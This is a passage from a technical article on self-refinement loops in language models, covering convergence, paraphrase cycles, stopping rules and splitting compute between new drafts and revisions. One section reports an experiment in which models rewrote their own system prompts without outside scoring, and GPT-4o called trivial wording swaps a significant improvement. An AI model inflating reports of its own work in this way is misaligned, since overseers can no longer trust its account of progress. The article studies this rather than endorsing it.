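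The experiment with different starting accuracies can't detect either effect. If each question has its own constant rates, the starting answer to each question eventually stops affecting the result, so the overall accuracy settles at the same value wherever it started. This would happen even if the average rates changed every round.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, found large differences between questions. They had an 8-billion-parameter model check and rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems for up to 80 rounds, keeping every rewrite. They focused on nine problems that the model had failed to solve by majority vote over 128 separate attempts. Voting across many parallel loops solved five of them. No single value of CS could describe all five, because accuracy rose quickly to a high level on two, levelled off quickly on another two with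 many loops still giving wrong answers, and was still rising after 80 rounds on the last.

The same experiment is evidence that this kind of loop can improve answers without outside feedback. Over all 60 problems, Liu, Zheng and colleagues raised the average accuracy of a single loop from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 set and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 set. A small chance of fixing an error in each round adds up over many rounds if the model rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one. Yang and colleagues wrote that their theory "almost announces the death" of such self-correction because the limits they calculated were not very high, but each limit is specific to a model, prompt and set of questions.

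The model's own checks were a poor way to decide when to stop. In a second version, the loop accepted a solution after five passed checks in a row and gave up after ten failed ones. It solved only two of the nine hard problems because it sometimes gave up too early and sometimes accepted a wrong solution.

Other experiments suggest that the fix rate often falls. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), a system had solved about 62% of its visual tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. It fixed about 21% of the remaining failures on the second attempt, 17% on the third, and an average of 8% on each of the next two. After the third attempt, its new plans mostly reused earlier sequences of tools with small changes.

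*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that repeated debugging usually became exponentially less effective across 18 models. This doesn't show whether CS falls, because even with a constant CS, the number of new fixes shrinks exponentially as fewer errors remain.

Yin Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models up to three rounds to fix their mistakes on 500 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku kept correcting mistakes, and by the third round they had fixed 68% and 61% of their errors, respectively. DeepSeek's chat model, the most accurate of the three, fixed 20% of its errors in the first round and then stalled. If it had kept fixing 20% of its remaining errors each round, it would have fixed 49% in three rounds.

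Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. They rarely make arithmetic mistakes, which a second look helps correct, so most of their errors come from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. The idea fits the results, but DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the models sorted the errors into types.

The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the next few rewrites, but it probably overestimates accuracy after later ones, at least when errors differ a lot in difficulty. A builder can calculate the limit by running one rewrite on each of 200 questions with known answers, then counting how many right answers the model lost and how many wrong ones it fixed. If the first drafts' accuracy is already above the limit, the loop should not keep every rewrite.

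### When the text stops changing

Most prose can't be marked right or wrong, so finding where a loop settles means tracking how the text changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite the abstracts of 50 machine learning papers ten times each. They asked for clearer and more concise writing with the technical content unchanged. In each round, the model received the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract, but no earlier versions.

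They measured the size of each edit by counting the characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to get from one version to the next, then dividing by the length of the longer version. At the model's default sampling temperature, the average edit size closely followed the curve

Δₜ = 0.0585 × *e*^(−0.923*t*) + 0.0070,

where *t* is 0 for the first rewrite, 1 for the second, and so on. The first term shrinks by about 60% with each rewrite, and the second is a floor. For an abstract of 1,200 characters, the curve gives edits of about 79 characters in the first rewrite, 36 in the second and 19 in the third, before they level off at about 8. By that stage, the model is mostly adjusting hyphens, punctuation and the odd phrase.

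Wu and colleagues counted a text as approximately settled when two edits in a row changed less than 2% of the characters and less than 3% of the word count. All 50 abstracts met this standard, after 2.4 steps on average at the default temperature and 1.4 at temperature zero. The standard is fairly easy to meet, since even the first rewrite changed only about 6% of the characters.

At temperature zero, all 50 abstracts also reached an exact fixed point, where the model returned the text unchanged, after 2.6 steps on average. At the default temperature, 47 did, after an average of 4.7 steps. But the model sometimes changed a text that it had earlier returned unchanged. In the final rewrite, only 56% of the abstracts came back unchanged at the default temperature, and even at temperature zero, 8% changed.

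In a smaller test, 15 abstracts from 2020 behaved much like the 2025 abstracts, though the first edit was somewhat larger and exact fixed points took 3 steps to appear instead of 2.6.

A text has settled when the model leaves it unchanged under a particular prompt, which doesn't make it the best text the model could write. In their experiment, Wu and colleagues instructed the model to keep sentences that were already optimal and to avoid needless paraphrasing, which encouraged it to stop. A request for a livelier opening might have led the model to revise the same abstract again.

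A bad text can also be a fixed point if the model leaves it unchanged, because no scorer is involved. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found the same stability in multiple-choice tests, where models kept their wrong first answers as well as their right ones.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the settled abstracts were better by giving Gemini 3.5 Flash the original, the first rewrite and the tenth rewrite of ten abstracts, all from the runs at temperature zero. Gemini chose the tenth version every time. Its average clarity rating rose from 4.0 for the original to 4.7 for the first rewrite and 5.0 for the tenth, and its average conciseness rating rose from 3.9 to 4.2 and 5.0. It found no loss of technical meaning.

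Gemini compared only the first and tenth versions, and it preferred the tenth all ten times. That is a clear preference, at least for this judge. At temperature zero, however, the text usually stopped changing after two or three steps, so the tenth version was often much the same as the third. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a few rewrites improved on one, but almost no evidence about the later ones. It also included no independently written abstract, so a better version could easily exist that this loop would never reach.

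Edit size is still useful to record, because measuring it needs no scorer and a loop whose edits have shrunk to a few characters is no longer searching.

### Cycles and endless rewording

Some prompts don't give the model the option of leaving a text unchanged. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, told models to rephrase a sentence while preserving its meaning, then to rephrase the result, repeating this for 50 rounds. They started with the first sentences of 150 book summaries, 150 film scripts and 150 BBC news stories.

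When the models always picked the most likely next word, the sentences usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. Qwen2.5 7B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and kept alternating between the two. A model that has to change something every time can't reach a fixed point, so the shortest cycle it can settle into has two steps.

Random sampling produced much more variety. In a longer test with GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0.7, the average chain contained between 104 and 163 different sentences over 500 steps, depending on the collection. In the last 50 steps, between 66% and 76% of the chains were still producing sentences they had not produced before. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

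The text can also drift in a particular direction. With random sampling, Llama 3.1 8B turned the five-word sentence about a prologue into one of 36 words by the fiftieth round. The prologue now offered "essential background information" and laid "a solid foundation" for events to unfold logically, none of which was in the original. Most steps look harmless because each added only a little, so a loop that compares each rewrite only with the previous version will miss the total change.

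Geng and colleagues used the first half of each 500-step chain to estimate how often the chain would visit each sentence in the long run, then compared the estimates with the second half. The estimates were slightly worse than assuming that each sentence would be as common in the second half as in the first. The chains had evidently not settled even after hundreds of steps. In theory, a Markov chain with a finite number of texts must settle eventually, but a refinement loop of five or ten rounds may stop long before then.

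Rewriting a longer text is less likely to reproduce an earlier version. When GPT-4o mini rephrased 450 paragraphs, it rarely produced the same paragraph twice in 50 rounds, though individual sentences often came back. "Hooray for best friends!" appeared in all 50 versions of one paragraph. A test for exact repeats of the whole draft would miss much of this repetition.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found two-step cycles more often. They had models paraphrase sentences 15 times, and each version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. For GPT-4o, the average similarity between versions two steps apart was 0.81, where 1 means identical. At each step, they generated ten candidates and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This is closer to always picking the most likely word than to random sampling,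 which may explain why their chains settled so readily.

They saw similar patterns when they asked for polishing, clarification or a more formal style. The similarity for polishing was 0.86, but this is hard to interpret because a text that barely changes also resembles the version from two steps earlier. In a review of earlier work, Gurkan and colleagues describe code that, when rewritten repeatedly, alternated between a few variants under some prompts.

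As the paraphrasing continued, each new version was more predictable to the models, but not necessarily better. Switching among four models or four prompts didn't break the cycle, and the other models' later versions were also more predictable to Llama 3 8B. Different models seem to assign high probability to similar wording. Geng and colleagues got more variety by switching prompts or models, but some sentences still came back.

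Geng and colleagues also translated sentences from English into another language and back. With French, GPT-4o mini returned the sentence about the prologue unchanged every time. Another sentence was originally "Elizabeth reads through Darcy's letter with a mixture of emotions." The first round trip put it in the past tense and changed "mixture" to "mix". In later rounds, "mixture" came back and then disappeared again, but the present tense never returned. Once the French version was in the past tense, nothing in the model's input showed that the original had been in the present.

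## Deciding when to stop a loop that keeps only improvements

Under greedy acceptance, the score never falls as long as the loop stores each draft's score. The text can still get worse if the scorer is wrong, but with a sound scorer the only downside of an extra round is the time and compute it uses. The loop should therefore stop when another rewrite is unlikely to improve the text enough to justify them.

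Gains usually shrink as the loop goes on. Each accepted rewrite has to be beaten by the next one, so some texts that would have been improvements earlier no longer are. If the model kept producing the same mix of rewrites, the probability of improvement could only fall. But the mix also changes, because the model now works from a better draft. In a good loop, the rewrites improve nearly as fast as the draft they have to beat.

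The share of rewrites that are improvements can fall steeply. When Hu and Tang had models rewrite instructions, only 4% to 39% of the later rewrites were improvements, compared with 75% to 100% of the first rewrites on the question-classification task. Using stronger models to write the instructions made little difference.

The probability can also rise for a while. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025), a language model suggested ways to speed up programs, and a compiler checked each suggestion and timed the result. Nearly 60% of the first suggestions were unusable because they could have changed what the program computed. That share fell in later rounds, perhaps because the model could see which suggestions had failed.

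### What independent drafts would achieve

A refinement loop should do better than a model that writes every draft from scratch, without feedback, and keeps the best. If such a model has written *n* drafts, all with different scores, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest is a new best is 1/*n*. That chance is 50% for the second draft, 10% for the tenth and 1% for the hundredth, whatever the model or the scorer.

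The expected number of new bests in *N* drafts, counting the first draft as one, is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*.

*Extremes and Records* (2019) explains that the expected number of new bests among *N* drafts is about ln *N* + 0.577 when *N* is large. Ten drafts produce about 2.9 new bests on average and 100 drafts produce about 5.2, so the last 90 drafts add only about 2.3.

A run of drafts without a new best means very little in such a sequence. *Records in a changing world* notes that new bests are independent events, so the twentieth draft has a 5% chance of being one whether or not the previous ten all failed. The chance that drafts 11 to 20 contain no new best is 10/20, or one half. More generally, doubling the number of drafts has an even chance of producing a new best.

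Feedback is worth using only if refinement beats this baseline on the same budget. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, compared the two on three geometry problems, such as packing 26 circles. They fixed the number of model calls and varied how a greedy loop divided them between more rounds and more rewrites per round. The baseline used every call in a single round.

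Xing and colleagues use a scale on which a score of 1 matches the best published solution. With 128 calls to an 8-billion-parameter model, the best division beat the baseline by about 0.12 on circle packing and 0.10 on a problem about distances between points. By 512 calls, the lead on the distance problem had shrunk to 0.02, because there was little room left to improve. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of refinement, because the best division was picked after seeing the results.

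Methods that make the same number of calls can also use different numbers of tokens, since a prompt that contains a draft and feedback is longer. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, therefore gave every method 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 40 programming contest problems with no known exact solution, so a program could always score higher. During the search, each method received results on five test cases. The table gives the final scores on hidden cases.

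| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent programs, keeping the best | 96 | 1,426 |
| One long chain of refinements | 36 | 1,458 |
| Six-step refinements, each started from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve: short refinements, mostly started from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

The six-step refinements beat the independent programs by 133 points while testing only slightly more than half as many programs. The single long chain beat the baseline by only 32 points, which suggests that much of its budget went to steps that gained little. With 50 test cases instead of five, the differences among the refinement methods were too small to be clear.

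### What a run of rejections proves

Many loops stop after a few rejected rewrites in a row. If rewrites are independent attempts at the same draft and each improves it with probability *p*, the chance of *k* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Even if one rewrite in five would be an improvement (*p* = 0.2), six in a row will still fail 26% of the time.

The same formula gives an upper bound on *p* after *k* failures in a row. At 95% confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), because for any larger *p* the chance of *k* straight failures would be less than 5%.

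| Rejections in a row | Rules out an improvement probability above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.39 |
| 14 | 0.19 |
| 29 | 0.10 |
| 59 | 0.05 |

It takes 14 consecutive failures to rule out, at the 5% level, a 0.2 probability that a revision will improve the draft, and 59 to rule out a probability of 0.05. No number of failures can show that the probability is zero, so a short run of them doesn't establish that the draft is a local optimum.

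FlashEvolve stops a refinement after two steps without improvement if it began from the best program, and after three if it was a fresh restart. The table shows that so few failed steps are weak evidence that a program is finished, but the rule only has to move the remaining budget somewhere more promising. However, the simpler method that always ran six steps scored about the same as FlashEvolve. The two methods differ in other ways, but the comparison gives no sign that stopping early helped.

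The calculation also depends on the rewrites being independent. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model may return the same failed rewrite 14 times, which is no more informative than one failure. If the prompt includes earlier failures, later attempts may be more or less likely to succeed than the first. With a noisy scorer, the count measures how often the loop accepts a rewrite, which may differ from how often a rewrite is actually better.

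For deciding when to stop, an estimate of *p* is usually more useful than an upper limit on it. If every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next rewrite succeeds after *k* failures is 1/(*k* + 2), which is one in eight after six failures and one in 16 after 14. This assumption tends to overestimate *p* for a draft that has already been through several rounds, so a builder with records from similar drafts should use those instead.

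### Weighing the next call against its cost

Even a probable improvement may be too small to pay for. Let *d* be the average gain from those rewrites that improve the draft. A greedy loop gains nothing from the others, so its expected gain from one more rewrite is *p* × *d*. If a point of score is worth *v*, and a round costs *c* for the feedback, the rewrite and the scoring together, the loop should continue while

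*v* × *p* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose a point is worth 10 cents, an improvement averages 2 points, and a round costs 1 cent. If the probability of improvement is 0.1, the next round is worth 2 cents on average, so the loop should continue. At 0.04 it is worth 0.8 cents, so the loop should stop. The break-even probability is 0.05. If the probability is estimated as 1/(*k* + 2) after *k* rejections in a row, the loop breaks even at 18 rejections, far more than most loops allow. If a round cost 5 cents, the loop would stop after two rejections.

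For independent drafts, this rule is exactly optimal. Economists know the situation as *Pandora's box*: someone can pay to open boxes containing random prizes, one at a time, and finally keeps the best prize. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each new draft as a box. The threshold τ is the score at which the expected excess of a new draft equals its cost:

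E[max(0, *X* − τ)] = *c*,

where *X* is the score of a new draft and the cost is in the same units. The best policy is to stop as soon as any draft scores τ or more.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draft carries a penalty of 0.02, the threshold is 0.8, and reaching it takes five drafts on average. Cutting the penalty to a quarter of that, 0.005, raises the threshold to 0.9 and only doubles the average number of drafts, to ten.

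In practice, nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance, and it varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold from the drafts written so far, and err on the high side so that an unlucky start doesn't end the search too soon. On two collections of chatbot requests, this method matched the quality of writing a fixed number of drafts while using 15% to 35% fewer drafts.

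### One threshold for the whole run

Refinement is harder to analyse because each rewrite depends on the current draft. A rewrite that gains little now might make a large gain possible later, so a loop that looks only one step ahead could stop too soon. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) identifies when looking one step ahead does not carry this risk.

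Their loop keeps the best program found so far and allows at most *N* rewrites. Let *V*ₖ(*x*) be the value of having a program with score *x* after *k* rewrites, assuming the best possible decisions from then on. It satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a decision now in terms of the value of the decisions that follow:

*V*ₖ(*x*) = max{β*x*, −*c* + E[*V*ₖ₊₁(*x′*)]}.

The first option is to stop and receive β*x*, where β is the value of a perfect score of 1. The second is to rewrite again, which subtracts *c* from the total, and continue from the new score, *x′*, which is never lower than *x*. After the last rewrite, the only option is to stop, so *V*ɴ(*x*) = β*x*. One can therefore solve the equation backwards, starting from *V*ɴ.

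Hammar and colleagues make two assumptions about how the score changes:

- **Monotone dynamics.** Starting from a higher score never makes the next score lower, given the same luck.
- **Diminishing returns.** The higher the current score, the smaller the gain from another rewrite, again given the same luck.

With diminishing returns, continuing becomes less worthwhile as the score rises. Each round therefore has a threshold score, and the loop should stop if the current score is at or above it. Having fewer rounds left can't make continuing more worthwhile, so the threshold can't rise from one round to the next.

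It can't fall either. A program at or above the next round's threshold will still be there after another rewrite, because the loop never accepts a lower score. The loop would therefore stop after that rewrite, so the only thing to weigh is the gain from one rewrite against its cost. That comparison is the same in every round. All the thresholds are therefore equal, and the whole policy reduces to a single number, α. At this score,

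β × (expected gain from one rewrite) = *c*.

Under these assumptions, looking one step ahead is enough to decide when to stop. If a perfect score is worth 10 cents and a rewrite costs half a cent, the loop should stop once the expected gain in score from the next rewrite is no more than 0.05.

To find the threshold, Hammar and colleagues ran ten rounds of refinement on 50 programming tasks with three inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini. A program scored 0 if it failed any test, and otherwise scored higher the less time and memory it used. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the total cost rose steadily by 0.25 to 1 cent per round. They fitted a smooth curve to predict each new program's score from the current best score. The curves for all three models met both assumptions.

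The fitted thresholds were then tested on 50 other tasks, with four values of β, the value of a perfect score. The comparison included fixed limits of one to six rounds and an adaptive rule that chose among 11 thresholds as it ran. The fitted threshold had the highest average value, after subtracting costs, in all 12 combinations of model and β. The best fixed limit was higher when β was higher.

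This is good evidence that a fixed number of rounds wastes money, at least for code with a precise score. An easy task may cross the threshold with its first draft, but a loop fixed at four rounds will still run all four. *The Debugging Decay Index* suggests a fixed limit for each model, based on how quickly its debugging becomes less effective. If the limit is set where effectiveness has fallen by 80%, it is two attempts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and four for Qwen2.5-Coder. This is better than using one limit for every model, but it doesn't account for how good the current program is or what another attempt costs.

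The threshold depends only on the current score, so a program that has just reached 0.4 and one that has been stuck at 0.4 for eight rounds get the same decision, although the second is probably much harder to improve. If the model can't reach the threshold on a task, the loop runs until it hits its limit of ten. It makes sense to combine the threshold with a count of rejections, so that repeated failure lowers the estimated gain from the next rewrite.

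The computation needed for each new suggestion may also rise during a run. In the experiment by Merouani and colleagues, it rose because every prompt contained the whole conversation so far and the model increasingly repeated old suggestions. Meanwhile, the gains shrank. The typical speed-up was 1.83 times after five suggestions, 2.32 after 15 and 2.66 after 30. As the computation per new suggestion rises, the threshold should fall.

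### Using the evidence from failed rewrites

Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, base the decision to stop on the rewrites themselves, including rejected ones. They point out that a flat best score contains little information, because it looks the same whether the rejected rewrites narrowly missed or were far worse.

They studied greedy loops that rewrite a model's instructions and test each version on a fixed set of questions. For each question, the result *X* is 1 if the new version corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 if nothing changes. Their test keeps a running total that starts at 1 and multiplies it, for every question, by

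1 + λ(ε − *X*).

Here ε is the smallest average gain that justifies continuing, which they set at one percentage point, and λ controls how much each answer changes the total. With λ = 0.2, a spoiled answer multiplies the total by 1.20, a corrected one by 0.80 and an unchanged one by 1.002. A rewrite that changes none of 200 answers therefore multiplies it by about 1.5. The loop stops when the total reaches 20, which would take eight such rewrites in a row. The test starts an additional total in every round, so early successes don't delay the detection of a later stall. When the loop stops, it returns the version from just before the gains appear to have stopped.

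The table compares this rule with running all the rounds, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. The accuracies are for questions the loop never used.

| Task | Stopped at round | Tokens saved | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy after full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| School mathematics | 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Office documents | 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

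The differences in accuracy could all have been due to chance, but the test on the office documents was too small to rule out a loss of several points. The rule correctly let the loop continue on a spreadsheet task, where accuracy was still rising at round 11 and went from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds.

The rule has a weakness that these tests don't expose. It depends on whether the average rewrite is an improvement, but a greedy loop can discard the bad ones. Suppose one rewrite in ten gains 5 points and the other nine lose 2 points each. The average rewrite lowers the score by 1.3 points, so the rule would eventually stop the loop. Yet the loop gains half a point per round on average, which may be well worth the computation. This situation is common. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the average rewrite after the first round lowered the score in every setting, by 0.2 to 13.5 points, although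 some rewrites were still improvements.

For a greedy loop, it is better to track the average of max(0, gain), which counts every rejected rewrite as zero. This average needs more data because it depends on a few successes. Noise in the scorer also inflates it, since lucky ratings count as gains.

### When a long plateau comes before a jump

All these rules assume that poor recent progress predicts poor future progress. Yin and colleagues explicitly assume that worthwhile improvement doesn't resume once it ends. Hammar and colleagues require diminishing returns at every score.

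The twelve-word notice about the residents' meeting violates the second assumption. No single move improves its score, so a rule that looks one step ahead stops immediately. Two moves would raise the score by a full point if the loop accepted ties. Looking one step ahead fails whenever a useful change needs preparation that doesn't itself raise the score.

In *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), scores on some visual puzzles jumped suddenly after several rounds without improvement. Each puzzle required working out a hidden rule. A language model wrote the first programs, and a conventional evolutionary search then altered and combined them. The search found four correct programs that were not among the language model's first attempts, after 22, 35, 50 and 80 rounds. Stopping at round 20 would have missed all four, and a correct program matters much more here than a nearly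 correct one. Since random changes drove the later rounds, these numbers may not carry over to a language model's rewrites.

*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) reports a milder case in which a language model did make the changes. The model improved programs that help find an optimal plan for a task, such as scheduling a satellite's observations. In every type of task, most of the gain came within the first five of 100 rounds. But in all types except one, the best program appeared at round 50 or later, and as late as rounds 90 and 99.

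The best of 100 independent drafts is equally likely to be any of them, so it falls in the second half about half the time. A late best therefore doesn't prove that late rounds are worthwhile. Here the best came in the second half for every type of task but one, which suggests that the search was still making progress, though mostly in small steps. Whether to run 95 more rounds depends on how much a small gain matters. They may well be worthwhile for a program that will run millions of times, but not for a notice in a stairwell.

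A flat stretch of scores can't be used to predict whether a jump is coming. The best guide is a few long runs on similar tasks, with a record of when each new best score appeared and how large the gain was. If large gains often follow ten flat rounds, the loop should continue past ten flat rounds before stopping. The pilot runs need to be long because a run that stops after three failed attempts provides no data on what a fourth would have produced.

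### Letting the model declare itself finished

The simplest stopping rule is to prompt the model to decide when to stop. Basic Self-Refine does this by checking the model's feedback for a stop signal. The decision may reflect whether the draft still has important problems, but it could also reflect a general tendency to stop early or to keep going. A rule that stops when the edits become small also relies on the model's behaviour, but it doesn't need an explicit stop signal.

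Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested this in 54 runs with six models. Each model started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. It could write a new version, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it, reject it or declare that it was finished. No outside scorer judged the versions. Stroganov told the model to make itself better, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked, and ran each combination of model and goal three times, usually with a limit of 20 versions per run.

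| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Average number of versions | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 4% |

Whether a run ended with such a declaration depended more on the model than on the goal. The share of runs that did ranged from 11% to 100% across models, and from 39% for self-improvement to 83% for free choice across goals. The free-choice instructions explicitly allowed stopping at once. The goal still made a large difference for some models. Grok-4 stopped in none of its three self-improvement runs but in all six runs with the other two goals.

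Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and the model still hadn't declared the prompt finished. The prompt stayed at about 200 to 300 words while the model kept rewording it. One version replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic" in the section headings, and GPT-4o described the result as a significant improvement.

To check whether such changes helped, Stroganov generated new answers under successive versions of the self-improvement prompts and had the same model choose between them without knowing which was which. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. For GPT-4o, none of 20 comparisons produced a consistent preference. For GPT-5.1, the older version won eight comparisons and the newer one three, with seven undecided. For these two models, the additional rounds therefore brought no visible benefit or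 did harm.

Claude Opus 4.5's newer versions won seven of ten comparisons and lost one, but most of those wins came from its first version, which replaced an empty prompt. The few later changes by the two Claude models were as likely to hurt as to help. That fits with their stopping early but doesn't prove they stopped at the right time, since nobody tested the versions they would have written next.

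In their code experiment, Merouani and colleagues told the model to issue a stop command when it found no more promising changes. It often stopped too soon, either after a large gain, apparently to preserve it, or after several failures in a row. Asking it to continue generally produced faster programs.

A model's declaration that it is finished is a poor stopping rule until someone has checked it for that model and task. With a scorer, this is simple to check by running the loop for five more rounds after the declaration on a few dozen drafts, then comparing the gains with the extra compute. If the gains rarely justify the compute, the declaration is a good way to stop because it takes little compute itself. If they often do, the loop should ignore the declaration and use the scores.

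## Getting past a draft that will not improve

When the score stops rising, a refinement loop can use its remaining budget to rewrite the same draft again, get different feedback, make a bigger change or start a new draft. The right choice depends on why the score stopped rising.

### Finding the cause

The first step is to sample a few more rewrites from the same prompt, because a short run of failures may be bad luck. Reading the rejected rewrites also helps, because sampling more will add little if they are nearly identical. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro kept revising a program that failed the same test each time. Its fifth, seventh and eighth versions were the same program.

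If resampling doesn't help, there are five likely explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer can't detect the improvement | Fix an obvious fault by hand and score the draft again | The score doesn't change |
| The feedback is wrong | Replace it with a correction written by a person | The next rewrites score higher |
| The model can't make the change | Give it a correct instruction and read the rewrite | The fault is still there |
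| The draft is a local optimum | Ask for a much larger rewrite, or refine several new drafts | One of them ends with a higher score |
| The draft is as good as it can be | All of the above | Nothing scores higher |

The scorer can detect an improvement to the twelve-word notice about the residents' meeting, because a better version written by hand gets a higher score. The feedback "add Room 4" is correct and the model can follow it, but doing so makes the notice too long and lowers its score. The remaining explanation is that the draft is at a local optimum, so the loop needs to make a larger change to it.

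The last explanation is the hardest to confirm. Several loops may end on the same text only because the model tends to produce it. In the word experiment by Song and colleagues, most of Claude's chains reached ATTITUDE, although hundreds of other words were equally valid. Comparing the draft with a text by a person or a different model is a better check, because a higher score for that text proves the draft can be improved.

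Some loops stall without anyone noticing. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested Reflexion, a method in which a model checks its own answer and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. A model with 1.5 billion parameters judged itself correct on all 300 mathematics questions, so it never tried again. On the harder half of the questions, more than half of its answers were wrong. Counting the loop's revisions would reveal the stall immediately.

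### New drafts or more revisions

The simplest way out of a local optimum is to write a new draft. But a new draft uses budget that could have gone to revisions, so a fair comparison gives restarting and revising the same total budget. On the programming contest problems in the previous section, refining several fresh drafts for six steps each beat both writing independent programs and revising one draft in a long chain. Results on other tasks are mixed.

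Gu and colleagues compared eight successive revisions with eight independent solutions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. From the independent solutions, they took the most common answer on competition mathematics and the program that passed the most tests on programming problems. Independent solutions did better on both.

Choosing among the revisions in the same way narrowed the gap on programming problems but didn't close it. Prompt length didn't explain the gap either. Gemini solved 63.2% of the problems with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of each question, compared with 62.2% without it.

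The main cause seems to be that the revisions were too similar to one another. Gemini's revisions had an average pairwise similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for its independent programs, on a measure where 1 means identical. The models also reasoned much less once they had seen an earlier answer. Revision therefore used fewer tokens for the same number of solutions, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to it.

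When Gu and colleagues gave the models error messages from the hidden tests as well as the public ones, revision caught up with independent sampling for two of three models. A real refinement loop wouldn't have the hidden tests, but the result suggests that revisions stalled partly because the models ran out of useful feedback once they had passed the easy public tests or got stuck on one of them.

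Mirzaei tested Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism on three small Qwen models from 2024 and two sets of mathematics questions. He compared this with using the same number of tokens to generate independent answers and taking the most common one. Self-Refine was less accurate in all six combinations of model and question set, by 3.6 to 6.3 percentage points. In five of the six, it was exactly as accurate as a single answer but used about five or six times as many tokens.

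Majority voting works for mathematics because correct solutions end in the same number. Good essays don't match in this way, so a scorer has to choose among them. Mirzaei also had each model pick the best of eight of its own answers, and compared this with a simple vote over the same eight. Picking was 5 to 17 points less accurate than voting for the two smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was 1 to 2 points, which could be chance. The benefit of writing several independent drafts of prose therefore depends on how well the scorer chooses among them.

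*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher with successive refinement than with independent answers, at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. The experiment forced both methods to use their full budget, so the model couldn't save tokens by repeating its previous answer. That may explain the difference from Gu and colleagues' results, though the models and questions also differed.

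How much it helps to start again also depends on the type of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared spending a fixed budget on one long attempt with dividing it among several shorter ones. They tested models released between May 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Separate attempts helped most on self-contained questions in medicine and other expert fields. They helped least when the model worked with files and tools, because starting again meant losing the work already done.

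McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit as many answers as they liked within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Both figures count a question as solved if any submission was correct. Counting only the last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, because models sometimes found a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

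### Splitting a budget

A hypothetical example shows why mixing new drafts and revisions can work better than using either alone. Suppose 5% of first drafts are correct. Another 35% have a sound plan but contain a fault, which each revision has a 30% chance of fixing. Revision cannot fix the remaining 60%. The budget allows 12 steps, each either a new draft or a revision, and a perfect test recognises a correct answer.

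| New drafts | Revisions of each | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 46% |
| 6 | 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 3 | 63% |
| 2 | 5 | 57% |
| 1 | 11 | 39% |

Repeatedly revising a single draft is the worst choice because there is a 60% chance that the draft will not improve. Writing only new drafts is also poor because it throws away drafts that one or two revisions would have fixed. Between these extremes, the exact mix of new drafts and revisions hardly matters.

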